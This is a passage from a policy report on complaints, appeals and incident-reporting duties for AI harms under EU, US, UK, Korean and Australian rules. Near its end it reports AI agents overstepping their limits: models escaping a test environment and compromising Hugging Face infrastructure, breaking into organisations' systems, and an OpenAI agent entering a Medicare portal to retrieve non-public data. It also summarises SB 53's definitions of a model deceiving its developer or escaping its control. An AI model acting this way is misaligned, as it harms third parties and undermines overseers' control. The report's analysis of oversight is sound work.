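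The removal duty also has limits, especially for AI images. To identify an image, the person must know that it exists and roughly where it is. Platforms only have to look for identical copies, but an image generator can make a slightly different picture in seconds. Ferguson has asked platforms to consider hashing, which gives an image a digital fingerprint so that software can recognise it later. This can help stop people from uploading the same picture again, but it may miss a newly generated one.

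The Act's coverage of chatbots is also unclear. The FTC (2026) explains in its warning letter that a covered platform must serve the public and either mainly provide a forum for user-generated content or regularly publish or make available nonconsensual intimate images. X clearly fits the first description, and a nudify site may fit the second. A general chatbot that shows an image only to the person who requested it may fit neither, although the removal duty applies once that person posts the image on a covered platform.

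UK law has a similar gap. Ofcom opened an investigation into X in January 2026 but said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the standalone Grok service, because the Online Safety Act does not fully cover chatbots. After talks with the regulator, Grok's developer nevertheless stopped the service from generating images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis.

In October 2026 Ofcom (2026) had gathered its evidence on X and was deciding whether the company had broken its duties on illegal content and complaints. If Ofcom thinks X broke them, it will first issue a provisional view and let X respond. The investigation covers how easily users could report illegal content and how X made decisions about their reports, so it could improve the reporting process for later victims, but it will not by itself compensate anyone whose picture Grok altered.

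The European Union has gone further by banning the tools as well as requiring platforms to deal with the images. Since 2 December 2026, its AI Act has prohibited AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent, as AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains. People can complain to the authorities or go to court. The ban should prevent some images from being made, but someone whose picture is already on a social network still needs the network to remove it.

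### Notice and appeal under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives people a more complete process than the Take It Down Act does, and it covers all illegal content, including defamation where national law prohibits it. Suppose someone in France finds an altered picture of herself on X:

1. Notice: she can report the picture even if she has no X account. X must confirm that it received the notice, make a decision and tell her how to challenge it.
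2. Reasons: if X removes the picture, it must normally send the person who posted it a statement of reasons. This has to include the facts behind the decision, the law or rule that X relied on and whether X used automated tools.
3. Internal appeal: she can challenge a refusal to remove the picture, and the person who posted it can challenge a removal. Both have at least six months and pay nothing. X cannot leave the decision on an appeal entirely to software.
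4. Outside dispute settlement: either of them can go to an independent body certified by a national regulator. It should normally decide within 90 days, and users pay little or nothing. X must take part in good faith, but it does not have to accept the decision.

The duty to give detailed reasons mainly protects people whose posts a platform removes. If X rejects the woman's notice, it has to tell her, but the DSA does not require it to give her the same detailed reasons. The law exempts most small platforms from the last two steps, although they still have to accept notices.

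Whether a chatbot provider must offer any of these steps depends largely on where the chatbot's output appears. The DSA requires hosting services, which store information that users provide, to offer the first two steps. The appeal steps apply to online platforms, which also distribute that information to the public. A private chatbot answer does not fit these definitions well, because the model writes it and only one person sees it.

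| Where the output appears | Notice and reasons | Internal appeal and outside dispute settlement |
|---|---|---|
| A picture that a user posts on X | Yes | Yes |
| A picture that Grok posts publicly on X | Probably | Probably |
| A chatbot conversation that a user shares through a public link | Possibly | Possibly |
| A private chatbot answer | Probably not | Probably not |

The DSA requires very large search engines to assess and reduce the risks their services create, but not to offer this appeal process, so classifying a chatbot as a search engine would not give its users a right to it. Holmen, who found the murder story in his own chat, therefore had better reason to rely on privacy law.

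Grok's connection to X makes its position less clear. Vergnolle examined the companies' legal and technical links and concluded that Grok is either part of X's service or a system related to it. X should therefore have included Grok in its yearly assessments of risks on its platform. None of the three it had published identified Grok as a risk, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

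The European Commission was still investigating X in early December 2026. On 2 December it also asked Google, Apple and Meta how they were preventing the spread of nudification apps, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). These inquiries could force companies to make repairs that no individual complaint would.

But a fine against X would not go to the people in the pictures. The DSA lets users of a service claim compensation for losses they suffered because the provider broke the DSA's rules. It also explicitly lets someone who never used X appeal after submitting a notice, but it is less clear that she can claim compensation. She may have to sue under privacy or personality rights law instead.

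## Complaints to regulators and courts

When a company rejects or ignores a complaint, the person who made it can go to a regulator or a court. Regulators can often demand documents, inspect a company's records and impose fines, which a user cannot do. But a regulator acts for the public, so it may use someone's complaint to investigate a company without resolving that person's problem. A court can award damages in an individual case, but the person usually needs a lawyer, money and good evidence.

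### The right to complain under the EU AI Act

The European Commission's first proposal for the AI Act gave no rights or remedies to people affected by AI systems, according to AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024). The final Act includes a right to complain (Article 85) and a right to an explanation of some decisions (Article 86).

Article 85 of the EU AI Act lets any person or organisation with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act complain to a market surveillance authority, a public body that checks whether products follow the rules. The law firm Steptoe's guide *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) notes that complainants apparently do not have to show damage. A charity that found racial bias in a hiring tool could therefore complain, as could a company that wanted to cause trouble for a competitor.

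The authority must take complaints into account in its supervision and handle them under its own procedures. The article, reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, sets no deadline and does not require the authority to investigate every complaint or send the complainant a decision. People also keep any other remedies they have under EU or national law, as the European Commission's *Recital 170* confirms.

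The complaint has to concern a breach of the AI Act, and harmful outputs often don't breach it. If an AI Overview falsely described a German musician as a sex offender, Google might have broken defamation or privacy law, but probably not the AI Act, which mostly regulates particular uses of AI and requires some transparency. On its *AI Act complaints tool*, the page for complaints at EU level, the European Commission tells people not to use the form for breaches of other laws.

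### Which authority deals with the complaint

The Commission's AI Office alone supervises providers that build a system on their own general-purpose model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. It also supervises AI systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines, including Google Search. National authorities supervise most other systems and keep responsibility for some sensitive areas, such as policing and critical infrastructure.

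If a hospital uses ChatGPT, a national authority oversees the hospital and the AI Office oversees OpenAI. A patient may not know whether the hospital or OpenAI caused an error, but the AI Office can forward a complaint to a national authority if the complainant agrees.

Complainants must give the AI Office their name and contact details, the country where the incident happened, and a detailed description of it. They receive a reference number, and the AI Office tells them if the complaint falls outside its remit. Only people with a professional connection to an AI company can report anonymously, through a separate whistleblower tool.

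Companies that build products on another firm's model have their own complaint route. For example, the vendor of an AI scribe could complain if its supplier withheld technical documents that the Act requires suppliers to share. But according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, the vendor must name itself, and the supplier can get access to the file to defend itself. A small vendor that depends on one supplier may therefore prefer not to complain.

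### What the AI Office can do with a complaint

The amended Act explicitly lets the AI Office use its powers after a complaint, even before it opens a formal investigation. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) sets out these powers in detail. The AI Office can:

- ask a company for information, either as a request that the company may decline or as a binding decision
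- enter its premises, copy its records and question its staff
- order it to provide access to an AI system and explain how it works
- order it to keep data that an investigation may need.

The order to keep data could be especially useful for generated outputs, because a company may routinely delete its records of the outputs other people received.

If the AI Office finds a breach, it can order the company to comply and fine it up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It can also impose daily penalties while a company refuses to cooperate. The money goes into the EU budget, so the complainant gets none of it.

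The company therefore has to account for itself to the AI Office, much as Bovens's definition requires, but the complainant has little part in this. When a national authority asks the AI Office to look into a system, the Office must say within four months whether it will act, and give reasons if it won't. An ordinary complainant has no right to such a reply, so someone with a strong case might do better to persuade a national authority to make the request, although the AI Office would still send its answer to the authority.

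The AI Office must publish its decisions when it finds a breach or accepts binding commitments from a company. A complainant could learn the outcome from the published decision, but there may be nothing to publish if the AI Office never opens an investigation.

### Whether the authorities are ready

Since 29 July 2026, the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal agency that also regulates telecoms and energy networks, has been Germany's central office for complaints under the AI Act. It handles some complaints itself and forwards others to the responsible authority, according to PCtipp's *Bundesnetzagentur übernimmt die KI-Aufsicht in Deutschland*.

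The Deutscher Bundestag's *Zuspruch für Bundesnetzagentur als KI-Marktüberwachungsbehörde*, an account of the bill in parliament, puts the bill's yearly cost at about €15.9 million for the federal government and €33.1 million for the states. Those sums cover all the work under the new law, so they do not show how much Germany will spend on complaints. The bill also capped fines for certain failures to cooperate with the authorities at €50,000, which is a very small sum for a large AI company.

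It is less clear how many other EU countries have a working procedure. When EU lawmakers postponed parts of the Act in July 2026, they cited delays in setting up national authorities as one reason.

The AI Office is also small for the number of companies it supervises. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers began in August 2026. The office first used those powers late that month, when it sent formal requests for information, including some to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The requests concerned companies' duties as developers of general-purpose models, and nothing suggests that complaints from the public prompted them.

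### Who can demand an explanation

The European Commission's *Article 86* gives individuals a right against an organisation that based a decision about them on the output of a high-risk system. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly serious way, and the person must consider that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The person asks the deployer, such as the bank, which then has to give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part the AI system played and the main elements of the decision. The person does not have to find out who developed the bank's software.

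Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists the Act's high-risk uses, which include recruitment, school and university admissions, credit scoring, public benefits, policing and asylum.

| What happened | Does Article 86 cover it? |
|---|---|
| An employer rejects someone after AI ranks the applications | Yes |
| A bank refuses a loan because of an AI credit score | Yes |
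| A health insurer charges more because of an AI risk estimate | Yes |
| A bank blocks an account because AI suspects fraud | Probably not, because the list exempts fraud detection |
| A doctor prescribes the wrong dose after reading an AI-written note | Probably not |
| A chatbot falsely tells a stranger that someone is a criminal | No, because no deployer has made a decision about the person |

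Most of the people in earlier sections would therefore get nothing from Article 86. It would be much more useful to the loan applicants who could not tell a fair refusal from a discriminatory one. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that people cannot challenge unfair or mistaken decisions if they do not know the reasons. But a bank can explain its refusal clearly and still refuse, and the applicant then needs some other law to overturn the decision.

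### When the two rights apply

Both articles have applied since 2 August 2026. The July amendments postponed the main rules for high-risk systems but not these two articles, as Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows.

Article 86 may still be difficult to use for now. The amendments also postponed the rules that classify a system as high-risk, until December 2027 for the uses in the table. An employer could argue that no hiring tool legally counts as high-risk before then. A rejected applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list of high-risk uses, and that lawmakers would have postponed the article too if they had wanted to. It is unclear which argument a court would accept.

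The treatment of older systems may create another gap. If a high-risk system is already on the market when the postponed rules begin, the Act will generally apply to its operators only if its design later changes significantly. On that wording, an employer might never have to explain decisions it made with an old, unchanged hiring tool. Public authorities and their suppliers have to comply by August 2030 even if their systems have not changed.

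The penalty for refusing an explanation is also uncertain. The list of breaches that carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover does not mention Article 86. The AI Office can punish breaches that are not on the list, but it supervises deployers only when they belong to the same company as the provider. For most employers and banks, the penalty therefore depends on national law.

### About 200 complaints to the US Federal Trade Commission

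Americans can complain about AI companies to the FTC. In September 2025, FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* reported on about 200 complaints against major AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. FedScoop had obtained them through a public records request.

The complaints varied widely. One person who had talked to ChatGPT after their son's funeral wrote that it had confessed to joking about sexually assaulting a child. A customer on a $100-a-month Claude plan said they could barely use it and got no answer from customer service. Another person wrote that losing GPT-4o had made them physically ill. Some complaints were about cryptocurrency services that people had confused with xAI. FedScoop could not verify any of the claims.

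The complaints were in Consumer Sentinel, a database that the FTC shares with other law enforcement agencies. An FTC spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency does not respond to each complaint but uses complaints to decide where to investigate and to warn consumers about fraud. The Claude customer might therefore help the FTC notice a pattern of misleading advertising but should not expect the agency to arrange a refund.

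Even if all two hundred complaints had been about ChatGPT, that would have been only one for every 2.5 million of its weekly users in April 2025. This probably shows that few people think of writing to the FTC about a chatbot.

The FTC does not appear to have released a newer count. On 30 September 2026 it confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers. It gave no details (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*), so it is unclear whether consumer complaints contributed to the investigation. The companies' own disclosures about misbehaving AI agents are another possible reason.

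### South Korea's backlog

Complaints can go unresolved for months when a regulator is not prepared for them, as happened in South Korea. The Korea Communications Standards Commission received 119 complaints about AI chatbot websites over more than three years. In October 2026 it had not finished reviewing 76 of them (64%), according to the Korea JoongAng Daily. Reviews of 43 complaints had lasted more than 180 days, including seven that had lasted over a year, and the longest had reached 494 days.

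All but eight of the complaints concerned content harmful to minors. They included 32 about pornography and other sexually suggestive content, 23 about content aimed at sexually exploiting minors and 22 about weak age checks. Seventeen complaints were about Zeta, an app whose users were mostly teenagers. While the commission worked through its backlog, Zeta grew from 950,000 to 1.54 million monthly users in a year.

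One employee handles all complaints about content harmful to minors, and staff change jobs every two years. The head of the commission's Youth Protection Division said this employee has no guidelines for chatbots and must decide alone how to handle each case. More staff would help, but they would still need guidelines.

South Korea can restrict minors' access to content that it designates as a "harmful media product", but chatbot replies do not qualify because the software generates each one for a single user. This leaves the commission's complaint process as practically the only regulatory oversight there. The UK's Online Safety Act and the EU's Digital Services Act are similarly hard to apply to private chatbot conversations.

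Kim Sun-min, the member of parliament who obtained the figures, wants time limits for handling complaints and clear rules on when the commission can extend them. A deadline would at least make delays visible, but without more staff the commission might meet it by reviewing complaints less carefully.

### How a report can show that a company knew

A complaint that achieves nothing at first may help someone else's lawsuit years later. In a negligence case, the claimant usually has to show that the company could have foreseen the danger and did not take reasonable care to prevent it. An earlier report of the same danger makes it harder for the company to claim it didn't know.

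In January 2026, Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters and companions. He later filed a version of the complaint without the original redactions. In it, the state alleges that the chatbots sometimes advised users to cut, starve or kill themselves, and that at least some of those users were children.

Kentucky's filing cites a March 2025 email to Character.AI's help centre. According to The Indian Express, a user reported that a chatbot had become aggressive, mocked them as a child with a mental illness and told them to throw themselves off a bridge. These are allegations, and it is unclear what led to the conversations in the filing. Character.AI has said that it prioritises its users' safety.

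If the email is genuine, someone gave the company a specific warning. The email doesn't show whether anyone at the company read it or what the company did next, so Kentucky would have a stronger case if it also found many similar emails or internal messages about this one.

A document's value as evidence also depends on its date. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in 2024 after a Character.AI chatbot allegedly encouraged him to do so. An email from March 2025 cannot show what the company knew before his death, but it could matter in a case about a child who was harmed in the summer of 2025.

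An email is better evidence of a complaint than thumbs-down feedback because it has a date, a sender and a description of the problem. Anthropic and Google store thumbs-down feedback without the user's identity, so the user may be unable to prove later that they sent it. Someone who reports a serious danger should also write to the company and keep a copy.

A complaint to a regulator does not warn the company unless the regulator passes it on. The CFPB forwards complaints to financial companies, so they cannot easily deny having received them. If only the FTC has seen a complaint about a chatbot, the complaint is evidence of what the FTC knew, but not of what the company knew.

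In January 2026 a lawyer at the firm that represented Setzer's mother asked the FTC for records on how AI harms children, including the agency's communications with Character.AI and Google's parent company. Law Street Media's *A New Wave of Litigation Over AI Chatbots* suggests that the records could help future claimants argue that companies were "on notice". The communications would probably help more than the FTC's internal assessments, because they could show what the FTC told the companies.

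### What courts have decided so far

Courts have said little about how user complaints affect an AI company's liability. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed most of the claims by Setzer's mother against Character.AI and Google to proceed and rejected the argument that free speech law protected the chatbot's output. The companies settled in January 2026, before the court decided whether they had known of the danger.

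Starbuck's case against Google may get further. He wrote to Google's legal department twice before the 22 outputs in his claim, so he can argue that the company already knew the accusations were false. Google could respond that knowing about some false outputs does not mean it could prevent the next one. That defence would be more convincing if Google could show that it had seriously tried to prevent them.

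Courts have given different weight to warnings that AI output may be wrong. OpenAI won *Walters v. OpenAI* in Georgia after evidence showed that it had warned users about mistakes, whereas the Munich court rejected Google's argument that readers should have checked the AI Overview. The two courts applied different laws to different products, so neither result establishes a general rule on whether disclaimers protect companies.

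No ruling appears to address whether offering a feedback button reduces a company's liability. A company could cite the button as evidence that it takes care, but the button could hurt its case if users sent hundreds of warnings through it and nobody acted on them.

This could tempt companies to make reporting difficult, since no one can show that they ignored reports they never received. Negligence law limits that temptation, because a court can also ask what a careful company would have found out. The EU's new ban on AI systems that make nonconsensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material goes further. If such images are a foreseeable result of using a system, the provider needs reasonable safeguards to prevent them and to correct "observed or reported misuse". A provider that ignores reports could therefore break the ban even if it never intended its system to make such images.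 The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### A complaint hotline for state attorneys general

US state attorneys general enforce consumer protection law and can sue companies, as Coleman did in Kentucky, but they need to find out about problems first. In *How an AI Hotline Could Help AGs Effectively Govern AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes a website where anyone could tell attorneys general about their experiences with AI. Ideally, all 50 states would run it together, perhaps through the National Association of Attorneys General. The attorneys general could use the reports to issue guidance and bring cases, and share what they learned with legislators and AI companies.

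Frazier wants a separate hotline because a general complaint system might not collect precise information about AI, and people might not realise that it covers AI. The FTC's 200 complaints support his point about awareness. Regulators could get the precise information more cheaply by adding a few questions about the product, the date and the output to their existing complaint forms.

He accepts that hotline users may not reflect the general public, and suggests inviting positive and neutral reports as well as complaints. This would give officials a more varied picture, but people would still choose whether to write in, and a company could encourage its fans to send praise.

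A hotline would be more useful for finding cases than for measuring how common a problem is. One detailed report of a chatbot encouraging a child to self-harm could justify demanding the company's records, even if the people who complain are not representative of users. Officials could still overlook harm to groups who rarely complain.

Staffing is a more serious objection. South Korea's commission fell badly behind with 119 complaints, and a hotline for the whole United States could receive many thousands, some of them fake or written by AI tools. Frazier recommends vetting submissions and protecting personal information but argues that it is too early to get "bogged down by these details". But vetting would probably be one of the hotline's biggest costs, and inviting praise as well as complaints would increase it. The states could start with a pilot that accepts only reports of serious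 harm and expand it if staff can keep up.

Frazier does not propose that complainants get a reply or a remedy. It would cost the states little to give complainants a reference number and tell them whether anyone had opened an investigation. The states could also forward serious reports to the company, with the complainant's permission, and keep a dated record. If the same thing later happened to someone else, the company could not easily claim that nobody had warned it.

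## Companies' duties to report incidents and publish figures

A public hotline can collect only the problems that people outside the company have noticed. Companies learn of many incidents first, through their own monitoring or complaints sent only to them, so some laws require them to report the most serious ones to an authority. In July 2025, only China and the European Union required this for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California and New York have since passed their own laws.

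### What counts as a serious incident in the EU

Article 73 of the EU AI Act applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as hiring tools and credit-scoring software. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, they must report any serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. A serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to:

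- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) counts a hospital stay, a physical impairment (even a temporary one) and a psychological illness that stops someone from functioning day to day as serious harm to health. The Commission wants reports of interference with fundamental rights only when it is significant and on a large scale, such as when a recruitment system excludes people by ethnicity. One rejected applicant with a good discrimination claim would probably not be enough.

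The system must also have caused the harm, meaning that the harm would not, or probably would not, have happened without the fault. The cause can be indirect, as when a doctor gives the wrong treatment after relying on a faulty analysis of a scan. The draft excludes harm from users' own unexpected errors but includes harm from misuse that the provider could reasonably have foreseen. Providers and complainants are likely to disagree about which of the two occurred.

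The scan example is a little misleading because, when an AI system is itself a medical device, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights. The provider reports physical injuries under medical device rules.

### Deadlines and the investigation

| Type of incident | Latest time to report after becoming aware |
|---|---|
| Most serious incidents | 15 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a serious incident that breaks EU law across several countries | 2 days |

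These are maximum time limits. The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one, and it can send an incomplete report first.

The provider then has to investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before investigating in a way that alters the system and could hide the cause. This could delay an urgent repair slightly, such as restoring an older version, which is often the quickest way to protect users. The provider doesn't need the authorities' permission, so it can save the faulty version and its logs, send a message and make the change the same day.

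The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures. Article 73 does not require anyone to publish the report or tell the injured person about it.

### How a user's report can start the clock

Suppose an ambulance service uses AI to rank emergency calls, which is one of the Act's high-risk uses. On 3 March 2028 a man complains to the service that the software gave his wife's stroke a low priority and that she spent an extra week in hospital as a result. The ambulance service is the deployer, so under the Commission's draft it should tell the provider within 24 hours of identifying a serious incident. If it cannot reach the provider, it has to take over the provider's duties, including reporting to the authority.

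If the man's complaint made the ambulance service aware of the incident, the 15 days would end on 18 March. If his wife had died, the deadline would be 13 March. However, Article 73 counts from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware, and it is unclear whether the deployer's knowledge starts the reporting period for a provider that does not know about the incident.

Article 73 also doesn't specify whether a company is aware of a complaint that nobody has read. The same question arises under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers security problems in hardware and software. Official guidance on that law treats a manufacturer as aware once it has made an initial assessment and is reasonably certain of the problem, according to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). If authorities read Article 73 in the same way, a company that reviews complaints slowly would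 get more time to report than one that reviews them promptly. An authority could reduce this advantage by asking when the complaint arrived as well as when staff confirmed it.

The Cyber Resilience Act is stricter in other ways. Since 11 September 2026, it has required manufacturers to send a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. They must also inform affected users.

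### What the 2026 amendment changed

The July 2026 amendment postponed the sections of the AI Act that define high-risk systems and set most duties for the companies that make or use them. These sections will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*).

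Article 73 is in a different chapter, which the amendment did not postpone. According to the amended text that Eduverse reproduces, it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply yet, so most providers probably have nothing to report under it until December 2027. When lawmakers reached their provisional deal, the law firm Pinsent Masons listed incident reporting among the delayed rules. The case for treating the right to an explanation under Article 86 as delayed is stronger, because Article 86 refers directly to the list of high-risk uses and Article 73 does not.

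The deployer's duty to inform the provider is on hold because it is in one of the postponed sections. The exemption for older systems with unchanged designs will also limit Article 73. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the exemption lets a provider keep selling new units of the same model after the new dates.

The amendment also changed who receives some reports. The European Commission's *Article 75* requires companies that the AI Office supervises directly, such as a chatbot developer that builds on its own model, to send their reports about high-risk systems to the AI Office. The office then passes the information to the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. If a system from a company based in Ireland harms someone in Portugal, the article therefore requires the office to inform the Irish authority,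 but not the Portuguese one.

The Commission was supposed to issue its guidance on Article 73 by August 2025. It published a draft that September and had still not issued the final version when the amendment passed.

### Rules for the developers of the largest models

A separate EU duty already applies to the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk". Since August 2025 their providers have had to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", although providers of models released before then have until August 2027 to comply. A voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines, which act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists as 2 days for incidents involving critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm, including harm to mental health. Companies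 then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

The code is more useful to complainants than Article 73 in that it asks companies to make it easier for users and other outsiders to report serious incidents. It also asks companies to look for incidents in places such as news stories and social media.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of "frontier" models, which are those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

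1. Someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk causes harm. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage, for example through a biological weapon.
3. The developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury.
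4. Outside a test designed to provoke it, a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

SB 53 also requires the Office of Emergency Services to set up a way for members of the public to report these incidents. The office must review reports from developers, but reviewing those from the public is optional. Ordinary users would also struggle to tell whether a model had deceived its developer. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, but from January 2027 the office must publish an anonymised summary each year.

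New York's RAISE Act, as amended, follows California's law closely but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours. Developers will report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, and it was due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

| Rules | Who receives the report | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 73 | National authority or AI Office | 2, 10 or 15 days | Probably little effect before December 2027 |
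| EU code of practice | AI Office | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Operating, for companies that signed it |
| SB 53 | California Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority for imminent danger | In force |
| RAISE Act | New York Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Due to start in January 2027 |

### One wrong dose under each set of rules

Suppose a parent asks a popular chatbot how much medicine to give a child, and it replies with the adult dose. The company's duty to report the error depends almost entirely on what happens afterward.

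| Outcome | Article 73 | EU code of practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parent notices the mistake | No | No | No |
| The child feels sick and recovers at home | No | Probably not | No |
| The child spends a night in hospital | Probably not | Possibly, within 15 days | No |
| The child dies | Probably not | Probably, within 10 days | Probably not |

Article 73 probably does not apply even to the death, because answering general health questions is not on the list of high-risk uses. The code covers the death if the developer learns of it and has reason to suspect that the model contributed. California's SB 53 has much higher thresholds. One death is far below the 50 in its definition of catastrophic risk, and nobody stole the model or lost control of it. The amended RAISE Act would probably give the same results as SB 53.

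These rules depend on how badly someone was hurt, so they can leave a common fault unreported if it hasn't yet caused serious harm. If the chatbot told 10,000 parents the wrong dose, and 9,900 noticed but 100 children became mildly ill, the company would probably have nothing to report under any of the rules. A single hospital stay might qualify under the code.

In a related criticism, *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) argues that the Commission's draft guidance assumes one system causes one event, and so misses harm that builds up over many events or comes from several systems reacting to each other. For example, fuel prices in Germany rose when pricing algorithms responded to one another without any explicit agreement. The draft is slightly broader than the paper suggests, since it covers large-scale discrimination,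 but it offers no way to add up many small injuries.

The Commission says high thresholds keep authorities from receiving large numbers of reports that need no action. South Korea's backlog of chatbot complaints shows how easily a small office can fall behind. An authority could still ask companies for a quarterly count of lesser harms instead of a separate report on each one.

### How the EU duty has worked so far

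In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that some of its models had broken into three organisations' systems during security tests. European Commission officials said that both companies had told them about the incidents before going public, according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (The Indian Express). *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the AI Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident but may not cover future incidents.

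In September a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) notes that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before it has to be reported, so the missing report does not by itself prove a breach. Informal contact can be quicker than a formal report, but it does not give the AI Office the scheduled updates and final report that the code requires.

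*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. The Commission would not have needed to ask for the number if it already had complete reports. Uuk also describes an open letter in which campaigners and researchers urged the EU to develop its own ability to verify what companies tell it, because the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations.

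Members of the public can do little when a company fails to report an incident. The AI Office's complaint form does not cover the duties of general-purpose model providers, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Companies that build on a model can complain about its provider, and insiders can use the whistleblower tool, but an ordinary user who suspects that OpenAI has hidden a serious incident has no equivalent form.

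### The Australian Medicare breach

OpenAI took almost three months to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had broken into a government website. The agent, which OpenAI was using internally, was researching medical spending when it got into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

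Emails and text messages that a minister later released to parliament show how the time was spent. The dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
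| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email | 84 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office hears about it | 92 |

The longest delay was the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the breach, which it found during a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. Better monitoring might have shortened that delay, but a reporting deadline would not have, because OpenAI could not report a breach it had not yet found.

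The next 29 days are harder to excuse. OpenAI attributed them to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. But most of the rules described above allow a company to send a short warning before it finishes investigating. A 15-day deadline starting on 12 August would have ended on 27 August, two weeks before the email.

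Probably none of those rules applied. The breach happened outside the EU, and because nobody died or was injured, it probably did not meet California's definition of a critical safety incident. Australia had no dedicated AI law, though its government now plans to introduce one in 2027.

The government caused some of the delay. OpenAI wrote to an inbox meant for security tips from the public, and nobody read the email for almost 36 hours. Katy Gallagher, the minister for the public service, admitted that staff checked the inbox only once a day and that it attracted hoaxes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, thought OpenAI should have contacted the government directly. He said that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had acknowledged that the company's protocols "were not up to scratch here".

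### What outsiders can check in OpenAI's accounts

On 16 September, six days after that email, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, along with six incident reports. None of the reports covered the Medicare breach. OpenAI puts cases that affect a third party on a "Slow Track", for security reasons, and says it intends to publish an initial notice about them as soon as possible. By 16 October it had published 19 cases, according to Fortune.

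Delaying publication is sensible while attackers could still use the same weakness. But the incidents with outside victims, which matter most to the public, may then be published last. OpenAI could publish the date and general type of each delayed case without technical details, so that people at least knew how many there were.

Outsiders can check these accounts best when someone else has records of the same event. In the Medicare case, the released documents include OpenAI's email and show when officials read it. Hugging Face has its own records, and the independent evaluator METR has published an investigation of that incident. If an agent misbehaves entirely inside OpenAI's systems, outsiders have only OpenAI's description. They also cannot tell how many incidents the company found but chose not to publish, so a rising number of reports could mean worse behaviour, better monitoring or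 more openness.

### The proposal for transparency reports

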